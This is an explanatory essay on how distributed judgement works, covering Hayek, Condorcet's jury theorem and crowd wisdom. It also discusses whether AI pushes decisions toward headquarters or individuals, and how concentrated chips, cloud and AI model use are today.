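# Concentration of cognitive capacity in AI systems, and what openness of models and infrastructure changes

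## What is distributed judgement, and why does it work?

In distributed judgement, many parties with different knowledge decide separately and can correct one another. Markets, juries, scientific journals and elections work this way. The alternative is for one body to gather the relevant information and decide for everybody. Most societies mix the two. For example, a central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country, while thousands of lenders decide who gets a loan.

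Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on this mixture because it supplies cognitive capacity, the ability to gather information, reason about it and reach decisions. For most of history, that capacity was scattered across people and the institutions they built. A single AI model can rank job applicants, draft legal briefs and suggest diagnoses for millions of people at once. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes AI as producing competent-looking judgement at near-zero marginal cost, and argues that a citizen's cognitive capacity now depends on which model they can run, who trained it and on whose data. Whether that strengthens or weakens distributed judgement depends on why distributed judgement works.

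### Knowledge that no single mind holds

The best-known argument for distributed judgement comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote during a long dispute over whether a central planner could run an economy without market prices. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no single mind ever has all the information needed to find the best use of resources. If one did, the problem would be one of pure logic. Hayek allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Society benefits from this knowledge only if the people who have it also hold the decision rights (the authority to make the choice), or if whoever holds those rights secures their cooperation.

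Reporting everything to the centre does not solve this problem. Statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also change daily, so a plan built on last month's reports is out of date. Hayek concluded that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot also has limited knowledge, since he sees only his own surroundings. Hayek uses tin to show how prices help. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who see the higher price use less tin or switch to a substitute, which then becomes more expensive, so its users adjust too. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to. Each combines a single price with private knowledge of a particular workshop, and together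 they save tin where saving it costs least.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reads this as a claim that the nature of knowledge makes decentralisation necessary, rather than one option among several. The tin example supports a weaker claim. It shows that prices can coordinate people who each know little, but leaves open whether some other channel could do the same. Hayek was fairly modest about the price system itself, saying that nobody had yet designed an alternative that preserved people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge.

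Prices are also a poor guide to matters of public interest, such as how much air pollution to allow. *The epistemology of democracy* (Anderson, 2006) treats democracy as a second institution for pooling scattered information. A law affects people differently depending on where they live, their work and their age, and they know those effects better than a ministry does. Anderson argues that discussion and votes convey this knowledge, while prices convey information about private preferences.

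### Errors that cancel

Distributed judgement can also work for a different reason, even when nobody has special local knowledge. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If the members' votes are statistically independent and each member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

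Take people who are each right 60% of the time. With three of them, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8%. With 101 of them the same sum runs over every outcome with at least 51 correct votes:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

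On average, about 61 of the 101 will be right, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. The closer each voter's accuracy is to chance, the larger the group must be to reach the same reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, the majority passes 80% accuracy with 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, 71 at 55%, and 1,771 at 51%.

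*Bridging Dependence* (2026) says the theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, do better than chance, judge independently, and all vote for exactly one of two options. If voters do worse than chance, the majority is less reliable than a single voter. For example, if each of the 101 people is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger crowd is right even less often.

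Independence is the harder condition to meet. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method at school. A secret ballot stops voters from swaying each other but doesn't remove these common causes. If 101 people all repeat one source, they are right exactly as often as that source, whether it is a newspaper or an AI model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which votes are independent only given the shared evidence. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100%. If the evidence misleads most people in one case out of ten and leads most to the right answer in the other nine, an enormous jury still gets one case in ten wrong.

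The case for relying on many people is also weaker when they are not equally competent. If one person who is right 90% of the time joins two who are right 60% of the time, and the majority decides, the panel is right 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. Matching that expert would take a majority vote of about forty independent people who are each right 60% of the time. Anyone who expects an AI system to outperform every human adviser can therefore accept Condorcet's theorem and still prefer to ask the system, at least on questions where its advantage is known and large.

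For numerical estimates a second result describes the gain from pooling. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page named, holds for any set of guesses. Let the guesses be $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, their average $c$ and the true value $t$. Then

$$(c-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of the crowd's average equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses, where diversity is their average squared distance from the crowd's average. This follows from writing each person's error as $(a_i-c)+(c-t)$, where $a_i$ is their guess, $c$ is the crowd's average and $t$ is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over everybody. The cross term vanishes because differences from an average sum to zero.

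Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average guess is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances of the guesses from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The crowd's squared error is the first average minus the second, 375 − 350 = 25. If all three people had made the same guess, with a squared error of 375 (about 19 sweets off), averaging would not have reduced the error.

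*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) warns that more diversity means a more accurate crowd only when the groups being compared have the same average individual error. If the guess of 125 is changed to 155, diversity rises from 350 to 950, but average individual error rises from 375 to 1,175, and the crowd's squared error increases from 25 to 225. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* objects more bluntly that the theorem is an identity, true of any numbers, and so cannot by itself show that diversity improves a crowd.

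The theorem also does not guarantee that the average is more accurate than most of the individual guesses, and a crowd's accuracy depends on how its guesses are combined. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. The true figure was 184 people per square kilometre, but the average guess was 2,644 because a few students were wrong by orders of magnitude. Across all the questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses, which gives extreme guesses less influence, raised that to 77.1%.

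### Mistakes that others can contest

Both theorems describe a single moment when people vote or guess. Much of the value of distributed judgement comes afterwards, when a decision turns out badly and somebody can say so. A customer turned down by one bank can try another. Appeal judges can overturn a verdict, and a rival laboratory can report that it failed to reproduce a result. Hayek saw ordinary commerce as full of such corrections, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver".

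Anderson gives the example of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. When the United States added prescription drugs to it, most people thought lack of money was the main obstacle to getting medicines. Few foresaw that many subsidised private plans, each with its own rules and forms, would confuse the people the law was meant to help. No vote count beforehand could have revealed this. Periodic elections, protest and a free press let the people who live with a policy report its effects. Anderson objects that Condorcet's theorem gives these no role, because a majority that is almost infallible from the start has nothing to correct.

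Of the three benefits, this one requires the least of individuals. Their initial decisions need not be independent, or even better than chance. But some of them must notice the mistake, have the standing to challenge it, and have an alternative available to them.

### Where distributed judgement fails

Herding is the most studied failure of distributed judgement. In the Zurich experiment, students in groups of 12 answered six questions, five times each, for money. On two of the questions they saw no other answers between rounds, on two they saw the group's average, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the diversity of the guesses without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth often ended up near the edge of the narrower range of guesses or outside it, yet the students grew more confident. An official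 consulting such a group would mistake its agreement for evidence that the answer was accurate.

Copying can be sensible for each person and still harm the group. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated people who each predict an outcome from a few of its many features. In some runs they learned alone, and in others they could copy a more successful neighbour's method. The most accurate majorities, but also the least accurate individuals, emerged when people learned alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong. The model's rules are simple, and experiments with real people are less one-sided. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes conflicting results, with discussion improving estimates in some studies and causing herding in others. Discussion does spread information,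 but it harms the group when it spreads conclusions faster than the reasons for them.

Polarisation is a different problem. If 101 voters split into two camps and each camp takes its view from one newspaper, the vote contains only two opinions, and the bigger camp's newspaper determines the result. That is still more variety than if everyone followed the same newspaper. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* proposes that people's habit of listening to the like-minded may preserve variety across a whole population. Polarisation probably harms the correction of errors more than it harms variety, since a camp that dismisses every criticism from the other side learns nothing from it.

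Adding more people does not correct a prejudice they all share, because their errors lean the same way and don't cancel out. Prejudice can also keep people from taking part. Anderson describes community forestry groups in South Asia that suppressed women's participation and so lost what the women knew about the local forests. Such a group may appear to use distributed judgement but lack much of the knowledge that would justify relying on it.

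### What "concentration" can mean

Writers who worry about concentrated AI have at least three different problems in mind, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged.

One form of concentration is ownership. Konwinski (2026), an advocate of openness, objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the field's best researchers are gathering inside a few private companies. *All Watched Over* (2026) points to a technical cause: developers have made AI more capable by using more computing power, data and energy, so the systems and the data centres that house them keep growing. Ownership determines who collects the profits and who can afford to compete.

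Another is common use, where many people consult the same models. This is usually called monoculture, and it threatens independence no matter who owns the models. A thousand hospitals could each own a copy of one diagnostic model and all miss the same disease. A single owner also doesn't guarantee uniform answers. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) fears that AI systems will show each user a different version of reality until citizens no longer share the basic facts they need for an argument.

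The last is control, where few people can steer the models or withdraw them. An essay from Loyola University Chicago calls this the classic question of control rights: who controls the systems through which expertise reaches people, and who captures the returns. The provider, the organisation that runs a model and sets the terms of its use, can change how the model answers or cut a customer off. A government that can order a provider to act may hold similar power without owning anything. Concentrated control most directly affects how mistakes are corrected, because people who want to contest a decision may depend on the same provider to do so.

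If everyone used the same excellent model, and anyone could download it for free, nobody could take it away from those who held a copy, but the monoculture would be complete. Ten companies could instead offer ten quite different models, each available only on its maker's terms. Users as a whole would then get varied answers, but each company would still fully control the service its own customers rely on.

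These questions arise separately at every layer of the AI stack: chips, the data centres that house them, data, models, the software that runs the models, and the applications people use. At the model layer, the main divide concerns the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its provider's service. Models can be open to different degrees. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that training, adapting and running open models still takes data and compute (processing power, chiefly from specialised chips in data centres) on a scale that only a few organisations can currently provide.

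## Does AI move decisions towards the centre or out to individuals?

Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot assumes that this person's knowledge is hard to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI that can do all the cognitive work people do will remove much of that difficulty. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. The economist Avi Goldfarb replied that the same technology could push decisions outwards.

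### Why ownership affects effort

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example the central office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. The three parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify in advance, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds.

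Because the bargaining comes after the effort, a manager who works harder has to share the gain, so she invests less than would be best for the chain. The shortfall depends on what she could earn if the talks broke down. If she owns her café, she can run it alone and still profit from her knowledge of the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns it, she leaves with nothing. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore set out this theory, the property-rights theory of the firm, in papers of 1986 and 1990.

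Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. The three parties, two managers and headquarters, can join in six orders. A given manager joins before headquarters in three of them and adds only what she can make alone, because the model does not let the two managers team up without headquarters. She joins after headquarters but before the other manager in one order, and last in two. Her incentive to invest is therefore 1/2 of what her effort adds when she works alone, plus 1/6 of what it adds when she works with headquarters, plus 1/3 of what it adds when all three work together. The last term is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it does not affect the comparison.

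Two numbers determine the rest. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how many times more her extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of hers alone. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Under central ownership headquarters brings both cafés to the partnership, so the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ*v*/6. Under local ownership it is *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

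$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > 1+3\alpha$$

Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés. So if λ exceeds 1 + 3α, all three parties have stronger incentives under central ownership, and it produces more in total (Proposition 1). This threshold is 1.6 if a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), and 4 if she could realise all of it (α = 1).

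The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a chain below the threshold, managers invest less under central ownership, but headquarters invests more, and that may be enough to leave the chain better off centralised.

### What changes when knowledge can travel

To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assume that a café is worthless without it. If nobody can transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the other café when it deals with one manager alone, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. The multiplier λ therefore drops out, and headquarters has the same incentive whether it or the managers own the cafés. Each manager has a stronger incentive if she owns her café. So when local knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership is better, however large the potential gains from coordination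 (Proposition 2).

AI weakens the assumption behind that result. It can turn paper archives into searchable data, pick up tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down) from recordings of skilled people at work, and find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no person could list. Perhaps only a shopkeeper once knew of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see it in till data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the test in Proposition 1 applies again. Transferable knowledge therefore makes centralisation possible but does not guarantee it. Where outlets have little to coordinate, λ is close to 1 and the condition is hard to meet.

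Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Suppose there are *N* outlets with similar managers and headquarters can process the information from only *K* of them. Proposition 3 says that central ownership wins if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the bracket comes to 1 + (11/9 × 0.2), or about 1.24. If headquarters can handle five cafés, λ must exceed about 2.5. If it can handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.2. In a chain where coordination doubles the return on managers' effort (λ = 2), the condition holds once headquarters can handle seven. This too is only a sufficient condition, and it assumes that coordination multiplies returns by the same λ however many outlets it involves, an assumption the paper calls quite strong.

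### Retail before modern AI

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from American shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central category managers decided which items each store would stock and how many.

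Over the same decades, single-shop firms' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

Nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI. Mrs. Fields used an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, and the single-shop figures stop fifteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rely on this evidence because earlier information technology also made local knowledge easier to record and process, and they expect AI to go further. The two company histories show that a headquarters with enough data can take over decisions in a business with many similar outlets. The national figures are weaker evidence because chains also grew by buying competitors, often with private-equity money. The paper also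 cites research that found firms investing heavily in IT grew mainly in sales and less in headcount, so "larger firms" need not mean more employees.

### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against their own conclusion. Some knowledge is hard to record. People often read a face or a tone of voice better than machines do, and systems trained on past cases can fail on rare ones. Distance would matter even if machines made every decision, because a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines would still leave some events uncovered, so a local system might need authority to act when one occurred. Governments can block mergers or require a licensed doctor or pilot to make certain decisions, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking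 share of the economy, and they point out that assuming a lasting human advantage contradicts the premise that AI can do all cognitive work.

They also concede that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a theoretical paper, puts much more weight on rapid change. A big firm has to keep rewriting its internal systems as knowledge advances, and the paper argues that this cost rises faster than the firm's size. AI would then help large hierarchies where knowledge stays useful for long, and small firms where knowledge soon goes out of date.

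### Goldfarb's reply

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI may centralise organisations but disputes which way knowledge will flow. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains sits at headquarters, while the franchise manual already sets many local decisions. If AI can extract a café manager's know-how, it can also extract that of headquarters. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers without belonging to a chain.

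Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but answer that coordination will still favour the centre where λ is high and α is low. Goldfarb's argument, however, implies that AI raises α, because a manager with good tools can realise more of the value alone. In the example of ten cafés that headquarters can fully process, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the threshold for centralising from about 1.2 to about 2.0, so a chain with λ = 1.5 would no longer meet it. The model takes α as given, so it cannot be used to determine whether AI does more for headquarters or for the manager.

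In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answered "Maybe" to the suggestion that AI could empower the periphery as much as the centre, and cited evidence that single AI agents beat complicated teams of agents. (The slides list Hitzig's affiliations as OpenAI and Harvard.) That evidence is about how to arrange AI programs working on a task, so it is of little help in judging whether a café owner with a good AI model still needs a franchiser.

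Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. He cites a field experiment in which individuals working with AI matched teams working without it on an innovation challenge. He also points to Amazon's marketplace and the online-shop service Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers who run their own businesses. This is a good objection to the model, in which coordination produces gains only when headquarters owns the assets. The platforms provide some of those gains without owning the shops. However, the sellers depend on the platform, so control over an essential service can remain concentrated even as ownership spreads out.

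All of this requires that individuals have access to the technology. Goldfarb expects it to spread fast, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of US adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. His prediction depends on competition between several models, which would limit AI developers' ability to centralise power through their platforms. Rules that permit open models would increase that competition. If one provider pulled far ahead and restricted access, this part of his reply would fail.

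He doesn't assume that decentralisation would be good, either. It could worsen polarisation and put cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and advanced weapons within reach of more people.

He also doubts the step from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. By the same logic, he writes, the possibility of decentralisation would bring a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism", and he leaves it to others to judge whether either inference is sound. His doubt is well placed, because the model compares ways of organising a single enterprise. If ten centralised café chains compete with one another, society still has ten separate decision-makers, and customers can go elsewhere. To conclude that central planning follows, one would also have to show that the chains merge or come under common direction.

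Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has forecast that AI will produce billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign that AI may amplify concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally represent radical decentralisation. Which interpretation is right depends on how many such companies there are and whose customers they take.

### Firm size and start-ups since 2022

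Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, test the prediction about concentration. They estimate each US firm's use of AI from the share of its job advertisements that list AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated. Growth in the share that was one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the top firm's share of sales. From 2019 to 2025, AI spread faster, but the associated rise was about a tenth of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

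They argue that cheaper AI raises concentration by helping the large firms that already use it, and lowers concentration by letting smaller firms start using it. In their model, the first effect dominates until about 15% of firms have adopted AI, after which concentration falls. The United States may be just past that point. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, based on a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. That is only three percentage points above a turning point that comes from a calibrated model in a draft paper, so it is weak grounds for forecasting a decline. Firms' markups (prices relative to costs) also rose with AI use in both periods, so competition has not clearly become tougher.

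Evidence on new firms gives Goldfarb more support. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) ranked industries by their exposure to AI, measured by how often people used Anthropic's AI model Claude for the tasks that workers in each industry perform. They compared the more and less exposed halves before and after generative AI became widely available in 2022. The number of new firms rose over 20% more in the more exposed half, and founders increasingly set up in places with little venture capital. Start-ups in that half also began with about 25% fewer employees.

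The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. The 20% figure comes from a commercial database with narrow industry categories. When Bena and colleagues used official business applications, sorted into much broader sectors, the difference was 3.8%. In *2026 New Business Formation* (2026), a survey by the payroll company Gusto, only 3% of new owners said they probably would not have started without AI, though half said it made the process significantly faster or cheaper. Owners may misjudge what they would have done without AI, but their answers make it harder to treat the 20% as a measure of businesses that exist only because of AI.

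Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found a smaller change in the same direction among high-growth start-ups. In markets more exposed to generative AI, there were 6% more start-ups, their average size fell by 4%, and total start-up employment hardly changed. Among start-ups founded before ChatGPT, those most exposed to AI cut staff, mostly in junior roles, but became more likely to reach the top quarter for sales. New firms are therefore getting smaller by headcount, contrary to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction, though the prediction could still turn out to be right if size is measured by sales.

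Small firms also aren't necessarily independent. Among start-ups whose products are built on generative AI, Bena and colleagues judged that only 5.2% had low dependence on other companies' models. About 44% depended on them heavily, and 51% combined them with substantial software or data of their own. The founders decide what to build and whom to hire, but most of their products would stop working properly if a supplier withdrew its model.

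### Who decides inside the firm

There is much less evidence on managers' autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that as a firm's AI becomes more effective and its data accumulate, decisions will move to the centre and most jobs will lose autonomy, except those that manage the AI. This is a hypothesis drawn from existing theories. No large study seems to have measured whether local managers now make fewer decisions because of AI.

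Surveys of AI use give indirect evidence. Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees. By early 2026, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among employees who manage nobody. This fits the view that AI centralises decisions, since senior leaders are gaining the new capacity first. However, Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it, so some use begins without a decision from the top.

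US firms are also advertising fewer middle-management jobs. Postings were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs reported by Quartz. The peak came before ChatGPT's release, and cost-cutting explains part of the fall. A drop in the number of managers also doesn't show whether their decisions move up to executives, down to staff or into software.

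The payments company Block plans to move decisions in both directions. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha, an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia, describe a "world model", a continuously updated picture of the business that AI builds from the company's records. They say it will replace the information middle managers used to pass up and down, so that specialists can act without waiting for instructions. That sounds like Goldfarb's empowered individual. But the software will also put together financial products for particular customers, such as a short-term loan for a restaurant about to enter a slow season, without any product manager deciding to offer one. Those decisions pass from many employees to one system that the company owns, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect.

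The essay describes a plan, and its writers have an interest in making it sound attractive. Munis (2026) notes that the essay appeared weeks after Dorsey cut Block's staff by 40%. Fortune (2026) reports that critics accused Block of "AI washing", using AI as an excuse to correct pandemic over-hiring, and that Block's finance chief denied the accusation.

KFC's restaurants in China are a closer comparison with Mrs. Fields. A University of Hong Kong teaching case (HKU, 2026) describes AI tools that help plan staff schedules and food preparation and spot patterns in complaints. New managers learn the job faster because the tools supply knowledge that once took years of experience to gain. Unlike the managers at Mrs. Fields, they are expected to judge when to override a recommendation. Knowledge has moved out to the managers, but headquarters still chooses the tools. A manager whose skill lies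 partly in the company's software may find it harder to leave and open her own restaurant. In the model's terms, α falls if she can't take the know-how with her. Goldfarb's independent restaurateur needs tools that she can keep when she leaves or buy elsewhere.

Managers can also slow the change. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched randomly assigned videos. Those who saw evidence that AI displaces workers became much less willing to adopt or promote it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. These were stated intentions, and managers under orders might behave differently. Still, a headquarters that wants to record local know-how usually needs help from the people who have it, and those people have reason to refuse if they expect to lose their jobs as a result.

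## How concentrated is AI capacity today?

Goldfarb's prediction that AI will push decisions outwards depends on several providers competing for customers. The number of serious competitors differs between layers of the AI stack, and market share is only a rough guide to their power because it does not measure how easily customers can leave. A company with a fifth of the market may have a stronger hold over customers who would need a year to switch than a company with half the market has over customers who could switch within a week. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can enter it and customers can switch at low cost.

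### Chips and the companies that own them

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia sells most of those. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90% in 2023. That figure leaves out other kinds of chips, such as the TPUs that Google designs for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and its own chips provide about three-quarters of that. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the total, so Nvidia's share of all AI compute can't be much above 80%. Even so, *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, from the European think tank cep, concludes that Nvidia's dominance has grown.

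Four or five customers supplied about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Nvidia disclosures collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its top speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Actual performance relative to the H100 varies with the task, and the data don't cover every owner.

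AI developers also don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had available in December 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates have wide ranges, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both of them.

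Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, though their share is growing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google, for example, splits its chips between DeepMind, other internal work and outside customers. The five owners' 71% share therefore overstates how much of the world's AI work they do themselves, and is a better measure of how many companies a large customer could rent from.

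### Cloud services

According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16%. Their combined share was 61%, the same as in 2023, when heise online's *Cloud Market* reported it from Synergy's data. It had reached 63% by late 2025. Google has gained customers mostly from Amazon, while the three companies' combined share has stayed roughly the same in a market that doubled in two years.

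Other published figures are higher. The OECD gives the top three providers 74% for 2023, and CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives them 67% for that quarter. The three providers are unlikely to have lost six points in one quarter, so the figures are probably based on different definitions of the market. All of them also include ordinary storage and computing, so none measures the market for AI alone.

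Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with shares of 2% and 3%. Neither is completely separate from the big three, since Anthropic rents most of its hardware and SpaceX leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

### Models and the people who use them

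At the model layer, the number of suppliers has grown quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks the best performance available at each price, which it calls the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. However, a model can reach the frontier because of its low price, so not all eight developers make the most capable models. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

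Use of AI models remains much more concentrated than their supply. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces (APIs, which let one company's software call another's model), according to *Open-weight AI* (2026), an essay on the World Economic Forum's website. The essay is by Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, which builds open-weight models and benefits if customers worry about depending on closed ones. The figure comes from a report by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Aigazine breaks it down as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, with Meta next at 8%.

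Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025), which is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's reported lead over OpenAI. It is less of a reason to doubt the three companies' combined share, which would be the same if those two swapped places. Sampling error is a bigger worry for the combined share. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% together, based on a survey of 150 technical decision-makers. A simple poll of that size has a margin of error of about seven points, so some of the rise to 88% within half a year could be chance.

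Three providers seem to have handled most of this business in 2025, though the exact percentage is less reliable. The estimate is a year old and covers only the United States. It doesn't measure how many companies use two or three of the providers at once, which would make it easier to leave any one of them. The ranking among the three has changed since the end of 2023, when Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half the market.

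Consumer assistants show a similar pattern. In *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* ("Winner takes all, or a hundred flowers?"), the Chinese commentator 防冷涂的腊 (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 8.9% to 27.3% and Claude from 1.6% to 8.9%. Their combined share rose only from 86.9% to 88.9%, so it does not reflect the shift among the three.

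The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, does register it. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. Ignoring the small remainder, the scores are

$$76.4^2+8.9^2+1.6^2\approx 5{,}900 \quad\text{and}\quad 52.7^2+27.3^2+8.9^2\approx 3{,}600$$

In one year, the market went from the equivalent of 1.7 equal-sized firms to 2.8. Menlo's figures for business use are equivalent to about 3.5 such firms, and Synergy's figures for the cloud to about 7. By this measure the cloud is the least concentrated of the three, although many writers treat it as the bottleneck. It differs from the other two in that the leaders' combined share has changed little and customers find it hard to leave.

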